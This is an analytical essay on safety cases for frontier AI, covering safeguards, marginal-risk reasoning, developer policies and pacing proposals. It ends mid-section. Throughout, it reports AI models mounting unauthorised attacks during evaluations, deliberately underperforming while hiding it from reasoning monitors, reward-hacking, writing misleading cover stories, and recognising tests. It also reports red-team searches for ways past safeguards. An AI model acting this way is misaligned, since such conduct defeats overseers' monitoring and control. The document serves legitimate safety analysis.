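OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if a malicious person misused it or if the model took harmful actions that nobody authorised. The safeguards argument has to cover both possibilities.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of deceptive requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it says it has mitigated, and it thinks others probably exist, as they do for any model of this type. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its experts needed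 to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours. That is a big improvement, but several hours is not long for an attacker who can share the method after succeeding once.

OpenAI hypothesizes that one bad response about biology matters little, because an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps and would risk being caught at each one. This seems plausible, but it is less reassuring for cyberattacks, where the AISI results suggest that a model without safeguards could carry out most of an attack in a single session.

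The evidence on unauthorised actions conflicts. OpenAI built a test based on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did, which helped persuade OpenAI that Astra was its most aligned model yet.

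AISI's results suggested the opposite. It set models difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation, with Astra's cyber classifiers turned off, and recorded whether they attacked software suppliers outside the exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a separate count that OpenAI published, out-of-bounds behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 once AISI more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra may also have realised that the targets were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. Still, the model's restraint did not carry over between these two tests, as it would need to for a safety argument that relies on it.

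Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour that restraint does not prevent, but OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about it than its predecessor's did. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra tried this covertly.

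This is also a problem for inability arguments, including the one OpenAI still makes about Critical capability in biology, because a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It also says that, without new ways to show that a model is aligned, it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it has not specified.

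### Selected users first

Some developers make different safeguards arguments for different customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It then offered its next model in two forms, with more restrictions for the public (Claude Fable 5) and fewer for selected users (Claude Mythos 5). OpenAI does something similar with Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified security professionals.

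The benefit for defenders is clearest in OpenAI's figures. A defender who finds a flaw often needs to build a working attack to learn whether it matters, but the same request from a stranger looks like preparation for a crime. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completes 2.4 percent of these attack-building tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rises from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. These figures show how much the model will do for vetted users, but not whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

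OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A developer that selects its users has to show that they are honest and will keep their accounts secure, instead of showing that safeguards will stop attackers. As with use by staff, this is usually easier to show, but selecting users does little to protect against the model's own actions. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, yet AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack during AISI's testing.

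Defenders' head start may also be short. Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Whether precaution puts off the decision

A critic could say that acting "as a precaution" lets a developer avoid ever deciding what its model can do. OpenAI used this reasoning about biology in July 2025 and again for Astra fourteen months later, when laboratory studies still could not settle the question. The company could sell the models and be praised for its caution without anyone having to defend a finding. If the true capability is higher than the company assumes, the safeguards may also be too weak, and the company will not find out if it stops trying to measure that capability.

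Adding safeguards before a dangerous capability is confirmed errs on the side of stronger protection. If OpenAI waited for proof, people would have weaker protection in the meantime. When the precaution turns out to be unnecessary, the main harm is that some legitimate users are wrongly refused, which seems modest. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with about 1 percent for its predecessor. A precaution can also lead to a firm decision, as it did for Astra's cyber abilities after 25 days.

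The reply is convincing if the choice is between stronger and weaker safeguards. But a company also has to choose whether to release the model at all, and that decision depends heavily on whether the danger is real. Executives might accept a 20 percent doubt about safeguards for a model that probably cannot help a novice make a pathogen, but not for one that certainly can. OpenAI could answer much of the objection by setting a date for the laboratory studies and saying in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the model.

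## Judging risk by comparison with other developers' models

Developers use inability arguments and safeguards arguments to claim that a model is safe enough to use. They can also defend a release without making that claim, by arguing that withholding the model would not make the world safer. This argument depends on marginal risk, which is the total risk with the deployment minus the total risk without it. Marginal risk can be small even when total risk is high. If a catastrophe has a 3 percent chance when a company releases its model and a 2.9 percent chance when it does not, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

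### Why stopping alone might not help

The victims of a catastrophe would not care which company's model contributed to it, so a responsible company should want to reduce the total risk, not only its own share. When several companies have models of about the same ability, a criminal blocked by one company's protections can try another's model. If a company with strong protections stops releasing models, its customers and researchers will move to companies with weaker protections. It will have less money for safety research, and lawmakers will have less reason to listen to it. Its withdrawal could therefore increase the total risk, which would make the marginal risk of continuing to release models negative.

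A company could therefore say publicly that the risk from AI is too high and that its own models contribute to it, and release its next model without contradicting itself.

Testers can check whether a criminal could use another company's model instead. It is much harder to check whether a company's withdrawal would make its competitors more careless, because that requires predicting other people's decisions. The argument that criminals could use another model also applies only to misuse. If a model acts against its developer's intentions, a badly behaved model at another company does not make it less dangerous.

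### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. As an exception, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

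The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
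| Well-resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Extend its current protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for expert, well-funded groups, with security to match |
| An AI system with wide access sabotages important work | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
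| AI automates research, including AI research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical development work, alignment tests and reports that outsiders review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

The right-hand column comes close to requiring a safety case, and Anthropic would like third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is good enough. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, though it expects to for known weapons and sabotage. For automated research, it says it cannot unilaterally guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

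Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever its competitors do. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after Anthropic's protections and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments".

The policy still promises delays, but only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are level and at least one of them is careless, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite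 the policy.

The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold in AI research. The old policy would have required a formal case about misalignment risks for any model that crossed it. But that same day, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

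After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic keeps this position in version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, and writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations where it has made no promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a separate policy on how fast AI development should go.

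In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company described the delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. The freedom to pause therefore had some value, but nobody outside the company could have relied on it beforehand.

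### When a developer must admit to the comparison

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But other companies' risks are unavoidable only if nobody can change what those companies do, and Anthropic spends money trying to persuade governments to change it.

Under Anthropic's rules, if the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how this affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report, but if the comparison plays a "major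 role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must explicitly approve it. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the comparison quietly, although Anthropic itself judges how large a role the comparison played.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

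OpenAI needs proof about a competitor before it can relax its safeguards, so they should stay as they are when it is uncertain. Anthropic's promises to delay, however, take effect only if it has proof about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information. It therefore has no duty to wait when it is uncertain about other companies.

OpenAI's clause prevents OpenAI from lowering its protections to the level of its most careless competitor's, but still allows protections that are only slightly stronger. If every company had the same clause, the least careful developer would largely determine how much protection the others kept.

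OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, sets an absolute rule that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If a competitor's release ever led OpenAI to use its clause, the company would have to show that the weaker safeguards still kept the risk at an acceptable level.

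### Comparison inside the company

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies to the reports on internal use that new laws require, recommends judging internal use by comparison too. According to the paper, a safety case for internal deployment should argue that the deployment does not pose meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools, but it does not have to show that the risk is zero. The developer can then concentrate on what makes internal use different, such as a more capable model, wider access or weaker filters.

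Comparison with public models works well for the risk that an employee uses an internal model to design a weapon, because a tester can measure how much more the internal model helps. It works less well for sabotage of the company's own research. Members of the public who use a released model cannot reach the company's training systems, so nearly all of the sabotage risk counts as marginal, and the comparison does little to justify accepting it. The company could make the new model look safer by comparing it with older models that its staff already use on those systems, but then each model it accepted would make the next one's added risk look small.

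Delaney and colleagues partly guard against this. They want a new safety case whenever a model's ability, inclination or opportunity to cause harm has increased since the last report. They also want a report every three months in case many small changes have added up to a large one. However, these checks apply to one company at a time, and small increases can also accumulate across companies.

The guide by Delaney and colleagues recommends comparison with other developers' models as the ordinary standard and cites Anthropic's policy in support, but Anthropic treats such comparison as an exception. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains, and a decision that depends heavily on comparison with other developers requires special approval.

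### An invented example with ten developers

In a hypothetical case, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and ten developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its share small, but together the models double the risk to 2 percent a year. Over ten years, if each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 10 percent to about 18 percent.

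The models might also be interchangeable. In that case, any one of them gives criminals all the help they can use, so the first release raises the risk to 2 percent and the other nine add no further risk.

| | Each model adds its own risk | The models are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no releases | 1% | 1% |
| Risk with all ten releases | 2% | 2% |
| Risk if one developer holds back | 1.9% | 2% |
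| Marginal risk of one developer | 0.1 points | 0 |
| Marginal risk of all ten together | 1 point | 1 point |

If the models are interchangeable, each developer can correctly calculate that its own release makes no difference to the risk, even though the ten releases together have doubled it. Each calculation measures what one company can change by itself, which is what its board needs to know. A government that could stop all ten companies should look at the bottom row.

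Defenders of the comparison can accept this. Anthropic calls the problem one of collective action and therefore wants rules for the whole industry. People still disagree about how a single company should behave until such rules exist.

### Who sets the baseline

In the example, the first developer to release adds 0.1 points to a risk of 1 percent, an increase of a tenth. The last developer adds the same amount to a risk of 1.9 percent, an increase of about a twentieth. A company that compares the risk it adds with today's level of risk will therefore look better the longer others have been adding to it.

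Companies use different baselines when they decide whether a model is dangerous. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

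A fixed date in the past prevents a competitor's release from making a company's own model seem less dangerous. Meta's wording, read literally, allows this, because once another company offers the same dangerous help, Meta's model no longer provides it uniquely. In the interchangeable version of the example, nine of the ten developers could use Meta's test to conclude they were below the threshold.

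But a fixed baseline can lead a company to withhold help that anyone can already get elsewhere. A company can sensibly use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and argue separately and openly that withholding the model is pointless because of what other models offer. Anthropic's rules roughly do this by requiring it to report when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

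### Whether competitors would go ahead anyway

Both versions of the example assume that if one developer holds back, the other nine carry on as before. If two of them follow it instead, and each model adds its own risk, the total falls to 1.7 percent, so the first company's decision prevents three times as much risk as it had calculated. But if its customers move to competitors that cut their safeguards to keep up with demand, holding back could raise the total above 2 percent.

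Anthropic says its example influences other companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, which matters enormously when many companies can build it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

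thezvi objects that Anthropic's example works in both directions. By racing to build more powerful AI, it encourages competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also argues that a company could set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by waiting than its policy assumes.

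Anthropic expects competitors to copy its safety practices but not to slow down if it does, and these expectations are in some tension. A defender could reply that a practice that attracts recruits pays for itself, while a pause costs revenue, so competitors will copy only the practice. That seems plausible, but it also suggests that Anthropic's example has the least effect on the expensive precautions that a really dangerous model would need.

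Another defence is that a promise to stop has little value if the company would break it under pressure from competitors. By saying in advance that it might go ahead, Anthropic warns governments that they cannot leave the problem to companies. This is a good reason for honesty, but dropping the promise may also have made stopping less likely, because a company faces consequences for publicly breaking its word. Competitors also have less reason to be cautious if they doubt that others will join them.

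Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to provide such a reason, but it applies only if there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for safety. If even one of them were careless or kept its safety work secret, the promise would not apply.

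## Requiring an accepted safety case before any use

Each of the defences so far lets a company use a model while doubts about its safety remain. A stricter rule would forbid all practical use, inside or outside the company, until someone with authority had accepted a safety case for that use. Until then, developers could test the model but not give it real work. Few people argue for exactly this rule, but several researchers have argued for most of it.

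### Dangers that come before release

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, set out the basic argument in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves may copy the model from the company's computers, or employees may misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research. Tests just before release come too late to prevent these harms, whereas car makers can run crash tests before sale because the main danger is to the people who buy the car.

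A company that runs into trouble during internal use can end the danger from that use by stopping. But METR points out that once a company has trained a model, halting further training does not make the existing copy any harder to steal. A rule that applied only once staff began using the model would not cover theft before then, so a strict rule would also have to cover security during training.

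Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, looked more closely at internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) count a system as internally deployed once staff can access it, even if nobody has used it yet. They mainly fear that a company will unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research or even to replace safety researchers. The model could then gain control of more and more resources without anyone noticing.

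Stix and colleagues also worry about models that do what their owners want. If AI research sped up greatly inside one company, a few people could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Most safety cases for AI cover accidents, misuse by outsiders and sabotage by the model, so a company could have an accepted safety case and still create this danger.

The same paper explains why companies will be tempted to skip checks on internal use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and the company that automates their work first can pull further ahead of its competitors. Stix and colleagues recommend tests for scheming before internal use, rules about which staff may use a model, and two new bodies inside the company to oversee these decisions. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their own models. Their scenarios were therefore mostly hypothetical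 in 2025, though incidents in 2026 have made some of them less so.

Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system's whole life. They point to choices that managers make early on, such as which training methods to use and whether to adopt a design that performs better but hides more of the model's reasoning. Some AI researchers have proposed separate safety cases for different stages, such as one for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object that the stages affect one another. On their view, a company could not satisfy the strict rule by writing a safety case the week before its staff got the model.

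None of these works goes quite as far as the strict rule. METR calls for companies, at minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and Stix and colleagues call for tests, limits and oversight. The strict rule would also bar all use of the model if doubts remained after these steps.

The best reason to require an accepted safety case before any use is that refusing a model is much easier before anyone depends on it. Once a model writes much of the company's code, stopping it delays every project, and the managers who judge the evidence will miss their own deadlines if they judge it harshly. A temporary exception may also have no end date. If the company has to settle the question first, refusal delays only work that has not yet started.

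The main drawback of this rule is that it delays the evidence staff use provides, and simulated work is an imperfect substitute. Some faults will therefore appear only after the safety case has been accepted.

### Whether using a model means accepting its risk

A more ambitious argument for the strict rule is that a company cannot use a model while withholding acceptance, because using the model means accepting its risk. An executive who gives an AI agent access to the company's source code is acting as if the agent were safe enough, even if no one has signed a document saying so.

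In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. He described belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as adopting a policy of using the claim as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent while privately believing that he is guilty.

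In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), Michael Bratman argued that what people reasonably accept can change from one situation to another even when their beliefs stay the same. He imagined owning a chair and a tall ladder and being equally confident that each was in good condition. He would sit on the chair without checking it but would insist on checking the ladder, because a mistake about the ladder could do much more harm.

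A company can therefore use a model without believing its safety case. As a precaution, developers already accept claims they do not believe. For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without concluding that it was. That kind of acceptance makes a company more careful, whereas treating a model as safe without believing it makes the company less careful and needs a better justification.

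The argument that use amounts to acceptance is partly right. A company that uses a model after considering the risk commits itself to some claim about safety, but this may not be the claim it declined to accept. Which claim it accepts depends on its precautions. For example, a company that checks every action a model takes has not accepted that the model is trustworthy. It has accepted that its checks will catch anything serious, and that claim also needs evidence.

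A company can also use a model without deciding to accept its risks. A manager who never thought about the risk has not adopted a policy towards it, and an engineer who starts an agent has no authority to accept a risk for the company. In both cases, people are exposed to a risk that nobody has decided to accept for the company. The strict rule would prevent this by requiring a decision first.

In Bratman's example, the person who climbs the ladder is the one who would fall, but a developer that uses an AI model can also put other people at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a model internally is worth $100 million to its developer and has a one in a thousand chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, say $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million and it expects to gain by going ahead. The expected loss to everyone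 else is $500 million, five times the developer's benefit, so the public has good reason to refuse a risk that executives would accept even if they reasoned perfectly about their company's interests.

METR makes a similar complaint about companies that develop models in secret, because the public bears the risk without knowing about it or consenting to it. But requiring everyone's consent to risk would forbid almost everything, including driving, so societies usually let a public authority decide on people's behalf. METR asks for less than that. It wants companies to disclose their protections and independent experts to scrutinise them. The risk to others is a strong reason not to let the developer be the only judge, but a weaker reason to forbid early use, which an outside authority might sometimes approve.

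### What employees told Axios

Some employees of AI developers doubt that anyone could write a convincing safety case for the newest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

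Mills reports two technical reasons for the doubts. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

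Two dozen sources are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's own finding that a monitor caught few of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate failures supports their account. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), from the 80,000 Hours podcast, also supports it and adds that Astra recognised safety tests as tests around half the time. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a host's summary, and the testers may have put their conclusion more cautiously. If it is accurate, the strict rule would have stopped the release, because doubt about a model's safety is enough to block it under that rule.

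An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic concedes the main premise of the strict view when it says that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and its spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training. But Anthropic does not accept the strict view's conclusion, since it still uses models that it has not released. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

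The employees' doubts could even increase the use that METR and Apollo worry about, if the companies choose an option that Mills reports and offer outsiders only products in particular fields. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies might release less to keep a competitive advantage. The public would be in much the same position if companies released less for safety reasons.

### Halting development when auditors are unconvinced

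A proposal called "safety-case-based pacing" would let outside auditors enforce a version of the strict rule. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. This goes further than the strict rule, since the company would have to stop its development work as well as using the doubtful model. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, defines the proposal and argues against it.

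On the same day, 30 November 2026, Amodei published his proposals for AI legislation, which partly resemble safety-case-based pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, according to *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The government would test the models and could block their training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. It would need a reason to block a model, whereas safety-case-based pacing would require the company to justify approval first. A model whose safety was unknown could therefore go ahead under Amodei's proposal but not under safety-case-based pacing. Amodei also suggests forbidding models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety, which would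 put more of the burden on the company.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks AI can be built safely, its benefits are great, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes of the first belief that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi, replying to his essay, sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this or why he would notice if it became false. In Cohen's terms, Amodei promises to stop if he loses a belief, whereas auditors would stop the company if it failed to persuade them. The difference matters because a sincere executive can keep believing in a project long after the evidence for it has weakened.

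Other critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under a permanent ban, no safety case could be good enough to allow the use of such a system.

Any system of outside approval also needs someone to set the standard. thezvi asks who would audit companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, and doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that a careless company couldn't easily game. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and that if it exists,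 protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody has said what probabilities would be acceptable, so an auditor would need to use a lot of judgement.

### Westover's objection that the test comes too late

Westover asks readers to imagine a magic box that reveals whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would be a mistake to slow down only when the box showed danger, even if the box were perfect. If a company discovers better ways to build AI, spies or criminals can steal those methods and build a dangerous model of their own. The box would not detect this, because the company's own deployment was safe.

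He compares the proposal to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still go over if the brakes work less well than expected. Companies would also find it hard to convince one another, or other countries, that they will stop at some unknown future date. If a company slowed down now, at some disadvantage to itself, others would have more reason to believe it and more time to reach an agreement.

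Westover adds that a test applied to deployment could discourage companies from releasing models or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking exercises. The public would then see less of what AI can do and might feel safer than it is.

Much of this applies to the narrow version of the proposal, which requires approval only for deployment. The safety case that Feakins and colleagues want would also cover development, and addressing METR's concern about theft would make security part of it. An auditor could then reject a harmless model because the company could not protect the methods used to build it. The problem of slowing down too late remains, however, because even a thorough safety case covers only one company's system, and a whole industry can become dangerous while each company's case is still good enough.

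### Whether auditors would refuse

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies and investors pressed them for approval. He expects dangerous models to receive official approval and companies to carry on much as before. Vague standards would also make it easy for auditors to favour some companies over others.

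Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had reached a related conclusion in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He argued that if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably fail to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and will probably not stop voluntarily when they fail. Events have mostly supported him so far, since OpenAI treated safety cases as a goal and Anthropic dropped its promise not to go ahead without adequate protections. Both companies have since accepted some delay for safety, but this falls far short of stopping until the argument is good enough.

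Greenblatt also thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report this criticism, reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share his worry about documents written at the end to justify a decision already made. Safety engineers call this practice "paper safety", and it is close to what Westover predicts.

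There is some evidence against Westover's prediction. According to Rodriguez, the people who tested Astra said they could not vouch for it, so outside experts can give an unwelcome answer. But their answer did not bind OpenAI. If it could have stopped a product worth billions of dollars, the testers would have faced much more pressure, and a company might not have chosen them.

If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a compelling case for a dangerously capable model, honest auditors would refuse every such model, and safety-case-based pacing would amount to a ban until the science improved. Westover wants something close to that, but he opposes the proposal because he does not expect auditors to keep refusing. His lesser concern is that it might pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A test without clear standards could be too lax or too strict,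 which is a reason to look for rules that are easier to apply.

### Fixed waiting periods

Westover would start with rules that do not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. His stopgap options include a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research, a similar ban on models made after January 2026, and a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research, perhaps zero or a tenth of the amount used at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would secure themselves against foreign governments, work on safety and develop a science of risk assessment. He would then seek an international ban until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, he would have the United States sabotage China's AI work to gain time, which could provoke retaliation.

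He argues that the attack on Hugging Face and security failures at AI companies already show the need to slow down. He also thinks the United States has room to do so, since it is several months ahead of China and much Chinese progress builds on American work.

Others have proposed waiting periods that would apply more narrowly or end sooner. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes forbidding any internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer registers the model with an auditor. The developer would register it by filing a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system the auditors examined is the one people are using. Filing a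 hash would help with this problem too. Under annawang's proposal, developers could continue training during the wait, because otherwise they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could also authorise early use in an emergency.

Anthropic waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

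| Proposal or practice | What it blocks | What ends the block |
|---|---|---|
| The strict rule | All practical use | Someone with authority accepts a safety case |
| Safety-case-based pacing, as Westover defines it | Deployment and further development | Auditors find the company's argument convincing |
| annawang's testing period | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
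| Anthropic's own wait, as reported by La Nación | Research on the next model's capabilities | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law, as reported by ПРАЙМ | Use to improve later models | For example 60 to 90 days, or longer if the authority extends it |
| Westover's six-month option | Use for AI research | Six months |

Inspectors could check a date or an amount of computing power far more easily than an argument, and a company would find it harder to argue its way around a fixed limit. But fixed rules treat careful and careless developers alike. Amodei gives this as his reason for preferring limits that depend on safety to limits on computing power. ПРАЙМ reports his view that a developer should gain directly from making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing power only slows everyone down. The same reasoning would count against Westover's six-month lag. But Amodei's approach works only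 if a regulator can tell a safe model from a well-presented one, and Westover disputes that regulators can.

Once the science of risk assessment has matured, Westover wants governments to consider the risks of deploying particular models when they decide how fast AI should advance. He therefore disagrees with supporters of safety cases mainly about what to do until then, and the two approaches can be combined. Every new model could be subject to a fixed wait, which auditors could extend if they were still unconvinced at the end. If auditors could not extend it, a company could start using a six-month-old model for AI research even if doubts about the model remained.

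## Incidents with models whose safety was not yet accepted

Anyone who defends using a doubtful model inside the company assumes that the developer can keep the consequences there. In 2026 developers failed to do this several times. Some incidents happened in training, when the developer is shaping the model. Others happened in testing, when the developer measures what the model can do, often with protections removed, or in practical use, when employees give it real work. A rule against practical use before the safety case is accepted would still allow training and testing, so it would not have prevented the incidents at those stages.

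### OpenAI's long-running model

In the incident most relevant to staff use, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model it had built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had restored limited access. It did not say when the pause began.

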